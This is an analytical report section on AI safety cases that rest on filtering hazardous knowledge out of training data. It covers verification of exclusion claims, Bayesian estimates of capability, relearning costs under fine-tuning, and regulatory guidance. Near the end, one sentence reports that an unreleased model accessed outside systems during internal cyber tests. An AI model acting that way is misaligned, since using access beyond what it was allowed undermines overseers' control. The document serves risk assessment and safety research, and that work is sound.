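A developer that can't justify building a full-size unfiltered model can more cheaply train matched pairs at several smaller sizes, although small models may be too weak to attempt the tasks that matter. It can also fine-tune a copy of the finished filtered model on the documents that the filter removed, which it already has. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this cost about $50 for a model of 6.9 billion parameters. If the retrained copy passes the test and the original fails, the test can detect the missing knowledge. The same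 experiment measures the cost of relearning, which the developer needs to know anyway for an open-weight release.

A retrained copy is an imperfect substitute for an unfiltered model, because fine-tuning might teach it the facts without the practice in using them that a long training run would provide. If the copy also fails the test, the developer won't know whether the test is flawed or the retraining was too short. The developer would also have to guard the copy as carefully as any other hazardous model and delete it afterwards.

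The matched comparison should follow the same rules as any other capability test. Both models should have the same tools and token limits, and the developer should report how each performs across the full range of limits. A gap that is wide at 1 million tokens may close at 50 million if the filtered model can find by trial and error what the other model learned in training. Li and colleagues recommend publishing test-recognition scores alongside safety results. In a matched comparison, those scores would also show whether the two models recognise the test equally often.

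## How far should a verified exclusion claim change the conclusion of a safety case?

A reviewer with a verified training record and test results still has to judge how likely it is that the model can do the dangerous task. That judgement depends on three probabilities, and verifying the training data changes only one of them.

### What verification can lower

Let d be the probability that the exclusion claim is false. Let h be the probability that the model is dangerously capable if the claim is false, and g the probability that it is dangerously capable even if the claim is true. Then:

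P(capable) = d × h + (1 − d) × g

Verification lowers d but has no effect on g, which covers everything that can go wrong even when the training record is clean. The exclusion test may have let some hazardous documents through, the model may have inferred the missing facts, or it may be able to do the task without them. For a deployed system, g must also include whatever users add through fine-tuning or search.

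Nobody has measured these probabilities, so all the values here are illustrative. Suppose h is 0.9 and d is 0.1, and verification lowers d to about zero. For a strong general model, g might be 0.3, and verification would lower the probability of capability from 0.36 (0.09 + 0.27) to 0.30. If the task depends on facts that the model almost certainly can't get any other way, g might be 0.01, and verification would lower the probability from about 0.10 to 0.01.

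The drop equals d × (h − g), which is 6 percentage points for the strong general model (g = 0.3) and about 9 for the other model (g = 0.01). Although the drops are similar in size, verification removes a sixth of the risk in the first model and nine-tenths in the second.

Verification changes the conclusion very little if the exclusion test misses nearly every hazardous document, because g is then about as high as h. The same is true if the model is too weak to do the task even after reading the documents, because h is then close to zero. The drop also can't be larger than d, so verification does little for a reviewer who already trusted the developer.

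In practice d won't reach zero. Suppose the reviewer's 10% doubt is entirely about a developer who hides the documents in 20 updates. Replaying 1% of updates would catch that developer only about 18% of the time, so a clean result would lower d from 10% to 8.3%. A clean result from replaying 10% of updates would lower it to 1.3%. With g at 0.01, the probability of capability would be about 0.084 after the 1% replay and 0.022 after the 10% replay.

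The formula also treats the claim as either true or false. One stray file makes an exclusion claim false without teaching the model much, so h is an average over many ways the claim could fail. It should be lower if the reviewer suspects the developer of carelessness rather than cheating.

### Adding a capability test

Now suppose the model passes a capability test that misses 20% of capable models and correctly clears 95% of incapable ones. If p was the probability of capability before the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

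0.2p / (0.2p + 0.95(1 − p))

| Evidence | Probability of capability if g = 0.3 | Probability of capability if g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's word | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Verified exclusion claim | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Passed test, claim not verified | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Verified claim and passed test | 0.08 | 0.002 |

Passing the test divides the odds of capability by 4.75 (0.95 / 0.2), whatever the odds were before. Verification divides them by about 1.3 when g is 0.3 and by about 11 when g is 0.01. With these values of d and h, verification lowers the odds more than a pass does only if g is below about 0.026. If only one is available, a reviewer who puts the chance that the model can manage without the excluded documents above about 1 in 40 should therefore prefer the test.

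The bottom row assumes that the test detects every kind of capable model equally well. Evaluators will probably have estimated the 20% miss rate on models that learned the task from hazardous documents. A filtered model that can still do the task must have acquired the ability another way, and testers who wrote their questions from the filter's list may not have covered it. If the test misses 90% of such models, it adds almost nothing to the verification. With a verified claim and a passed test, the probability of capability is then 0.29 instead of 0.08 when g is 0.3, and 0.0095 instead of 0.002 when g is 0.01.

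In the g = 0.3 example, the same flawed test without verification lowers the probability from 0.36 to 0.30, the same drop that verification gives alone. The test catches models that learned from the excluded documents, and verification already rules those models out, so both kinds of evidence address the same doubt.

Evaluators could check for this problem with a harmless stand-in task. They would teach a filtered model a different way to reach the same result, then see whether the test detects the new ability.

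### Which experiments could estimate g?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from benign data that has passed a filter. That is a large part of what g measures. The paper interprets the evidence so far as showing that filtering can build durable safeguards into a model when it removes entire science or engineering domains, but not when it removes niche scientific topics.

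Showing by counting that g is below 0.01 would take about 300 independent cases without a failure, the same number as for a filter's miss rate. No developer will train 300 large filtered models, but a single training run could include many exclusions. Researchers would choose several hundred harmless specialist tasks, each of which seems to depend on facts found in only a few documents, and remove all of those documents from the training data. They would then count how many of the tasks the finished model can still do.

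Testing an unfiltered twin would show which tasks a model of that size can do at all and give an estimate of h. Repeating the count with search switched on, and again after fine-tuning, would give a separate g for each kind of deployment.

The cases wouldn't be fully independent, because they would share one model and one filter, and harmless facts may be easier or harder to infer than hazardous ones. Experiments on pretraining data are also expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Even so, a rough count would be a better basis for g than intuition. The closest thing to such a count today is Moonshot's comparison, in which the model trained without security data still solved 81% of the attack tasks. This suggests that g is high for cyber, at least when the exclusion starts late.

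### Confidence in the argument

A calculated probability of 0.01 is only as reliable as the reasons for believing that g is 0.01. Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain the difference between a prediction and the confidence it deserves. A forecaster may predict sun all day. If past records show that such predictions are wrong one time in 20, the 95% confidence describes how reliable the forecaster's method is.

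Doubt about the argument behind a forecast can add more to the estimated risk than the forecast does. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in the argument that g, the probability that the model has the capability despite the exclusion, is 0.01, and thinks g would be 0.3 if the argument is wrong. Even if the exclusion is perfectly verified, so that a better training record could not lower the risk further, the probability of capability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039, about four times the forecast of 0.01.

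Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby that checks the logic of a safety case before assigning any numbers. Reviewers investigate each defeater, and if they can't refute it, the claim it threatens and every claim above it count as unsupported. For example, if they can't refute the defeater "a strong model could infer the missing facts", premise 2 is unsupported, and so is the inability claim, however good the proof of premise 1 is.

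The developer can try to have a leftover doubt accepted as a residual risk, but someone has to assess how likely and how serious that risk is. Barrett and colleagues found this difficult for new kinds of cyberattack, because experts can't easily estimate the risk of an attack that nobody can describe. Specialists would have the same difficulty with routes to a dangerous capability that none of them has thought of.

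To find defeaters, they recommend assigning some people to attack the case, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare this to a trial with a defence and a prosecution. An argument from training data could easily contain two of the common faults on their checklist. One is equivocation, for example if "knowledge" means the content of certain documents in one claim and the ability to do a task in the next. The other is circularity. Their example is a test built on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability it is supposed to measure, and a test that covers only the excluded documents comes close to this.

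They also leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise a reviewer's confidence or only restore it to its level before anyone raised the doubt. For exclusion claims, the formula shows that this depends on the value of d the reviewer was already using. A reviewer who had assumed that the developer was telling the truth was using d = 0, and verification only justifies that assumption. A reviewer who had allowed for a 10% chance of a false claim should become more confident.

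When reviewers do assign numbers, they can use a rule from Assurance 2.0 that holds even if the premises aren't independent. The doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. If a reviewer has 10% doubt about each of the four premises, confidence in the inability argument is at least 60%, and verifying premise 1 raises that minimum to 70%. To guarantee at least 95% confidence, the doubts about the other three premises could total no more than 5%. If a premise fails, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

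### Are the numbers worth having?

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, even for a small piece of a cyber safety case. Two experts may give very different probabilities without being able to explain why. The team suggests using several language models as the experts, which would make the process reproducible and easier to inspect. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and language models trained on similar text may overlook the same things.

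Another objection is that people will compare the result with a risk limit, though it can't show that the limit is met. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A 0.002 probability of capability is not the probability of such an event, so the yearly chance that a capable model leads to one would also have to be below 1 in 20,000 to meet the limit. If the probability of capability is 0.08, that chance would have to be below 1 in 800,000. No test or training record could establish either figure.

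These objections are convincing against using the formula to certify that a system is safe, but less so against using it to decide which doubt to work on. A reviewer could ask the developer for the range of g over which its conclusion holds. For example, with a verified claim and an independent test of the quality assumed above, g must be below about 0.046 for the probability of capability to be below 1%. If the specialists can't agree that g is that low, the developer should spend its money on experiments that help estimate g, not on replaying more of the training run.

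### Three claims a developer could make

Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a strong claim that reviewers can't be very confident in and a weaker claim that they can be very confident in. There are three main options for an exclusion claim.

An **inability** claim is that the system cannot do task X, whatever users ask it or give it. This requires a low g for the system as people will use it, including any documents or tools they can add and any changes they can make. It also requires tests of the whole task by people who didn't design the filter. Verifying the exclusion helps only if nothing outside the training data can supply the missing facts.

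Fine-tuning experiments can support a narrower claim about relearning, that the model still scores below a stated level after fine-tuning on at most B tokens. The experiments must include fine-tuning on the excluded documents, B must be more than an attacker is likely to use, and the claim needs an expiry date.

**Absence of one route** is the claim that no document that fails the exclusion test entered training and that the unmodified model cannot supply certain facts from memory. The record has to cover any earlier weights and teacher models, and the developer has to report the filter's miss rate for each subject and the results of closed-book tests. This claim doesn't rule out the capability, but verification supports this claim more directly than the other two.

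How useful each claim is depends on the deployment:

| Deployment | Inability | Bound on relearning cost | Absence of one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model without tools | Possible if g is low, but not for documents that users paste in | Relevant to stolen weights and fine-tuning services | Useful, because few other routes are open |
| Closed agent with search | Needs tests with search switched on | Relevant to stolen weights and fine-tuning services | Often true but of little use, because search can supply the facts |
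| Open-weight general model | Needs worst-case tests with fine-tuning and tools | The most useful claim, if the bound is high enough | True only of the original file |
| Narrow biological model | Possible if the weights stay private | Measurable, but probably very low | Useful if stated separately for each group of organisms |

Verification can change the conclusion most when the model is closed and has no tools. The company controls the weights, so g depends mostly on the filter and on what the model can infer. If specialists have good reason to put g near 0.01, verifying the record could remove most of the remaining risk.

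Adding search to the same model might raise g from 0.01 to 0.3, and verification would then remove only a sixth of the risk. A developer that doesn't restrict what the agent can read should base its safety case on tests of the complete agent and on the controls on what the agent may do.

For an open-weight general model, the developer must decide whose fine-tuning the bound should cover. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI company. Because modified copies spread, B should exceed what a professional team would use, even if the threat model is about an amateur.

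Existing experiments test far less extra training than a demanding safety case would cover. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a safety buffer that covers extra training with 10% of the pretraining compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained their model on 550 billion tokens, so a buffer of that size would be about 55 billion tokens. They fine-tuned it on 305 million, about 180 times fewer. Their result is good evidence that the model resists attacks that use little compute, but an open-weight safety case may need to cover attacks that use much more.

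Buhl and colleagues also suggest safety cases for biological design tools. A narrow model of proteins or DNA has some advantages. Databases label sequences by organism, so the exclusion test can be a simple rule, and the model can't plan a project or search the web by itself. But the relearning bound is probably tiny, since Maiwald and colleagues needed less than $80 to retrain their largest protein model. If the weights are public, a developer could honestly claim that the training data excluded a certain virus family, but not that the exclusion would stop someone with basic technical skill. Keeping the weights private and refusing to fine-tune on viral data would make the same exclusion much more useful.

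### What official guidance accepts

Official guidance now treats filtering as a promising safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that removing harmful training data prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. They also identify a key gap in the evidence on how well technical defences for open-weight models, including filtering, work in the real world. They want developers to evaluate the risks of an open-weight model before release, using both the usual methods and additional tests that allow for fine-tuning.

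*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is also positive about filtering and suggests that developers share filters for content such as bioweapon protocols, because no developer benefits from training on such content. A shared filter would let specialists measure one miss rate instead of dozens, but if it missed a subject, every developer's models could learn it.

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists data filtering as an example safeguard, but the example concerns data that might teach a model bad tendencies, not hazardous knowledge. Companies that sign the code agree to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The code also includes reviews of training data as one way to gather background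 information, such as signs of tampering. Companies use this information to help design their model tests, which must be at least state of the art.

The appendices in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* add that testers must be as skilled as the relevant attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Testers must also test safeguards under attack, to the extent that the company's conclusion relies on those safeguards. A company that relied on data filtering would therefore have to test whether fine-tuning undoes it.

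The code lets companies skip some work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks of both general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Its safeguards must also have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A company could use a training record to help show that both models had the same filtering, but it would still have to run the benchmarks.

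A verified exclusion claim would fit better in the report that companies send to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. In it, the company has to justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If the justification relies on excluded data, that list should include fine-tuning and web access. The EU's code of practice also gives extra training and new tools as examples of changes that can require an updated report.

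Among developers, the Chinese company Z.AI has taken the clearest position on filtering. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written with Concordia AI, describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available but "not a complete defense". The framework treats worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release.

Reflection AI gave little weight to filtering when it assessed its open-weight model Beam. Its pretraining filters covered duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and the company plans to add filters for specific harms. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. The company still rated the model's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially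 add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. That rating rests on tests and comparisons, and is compatible with Beam having a lot of hazardous knowledge.

The largest American companies keep revising their rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, provides for risk reports and outside review of them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with the EU code and California law, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a useful precedent because the company ran its worst-case tests even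 though it had filtered the model's biology data.
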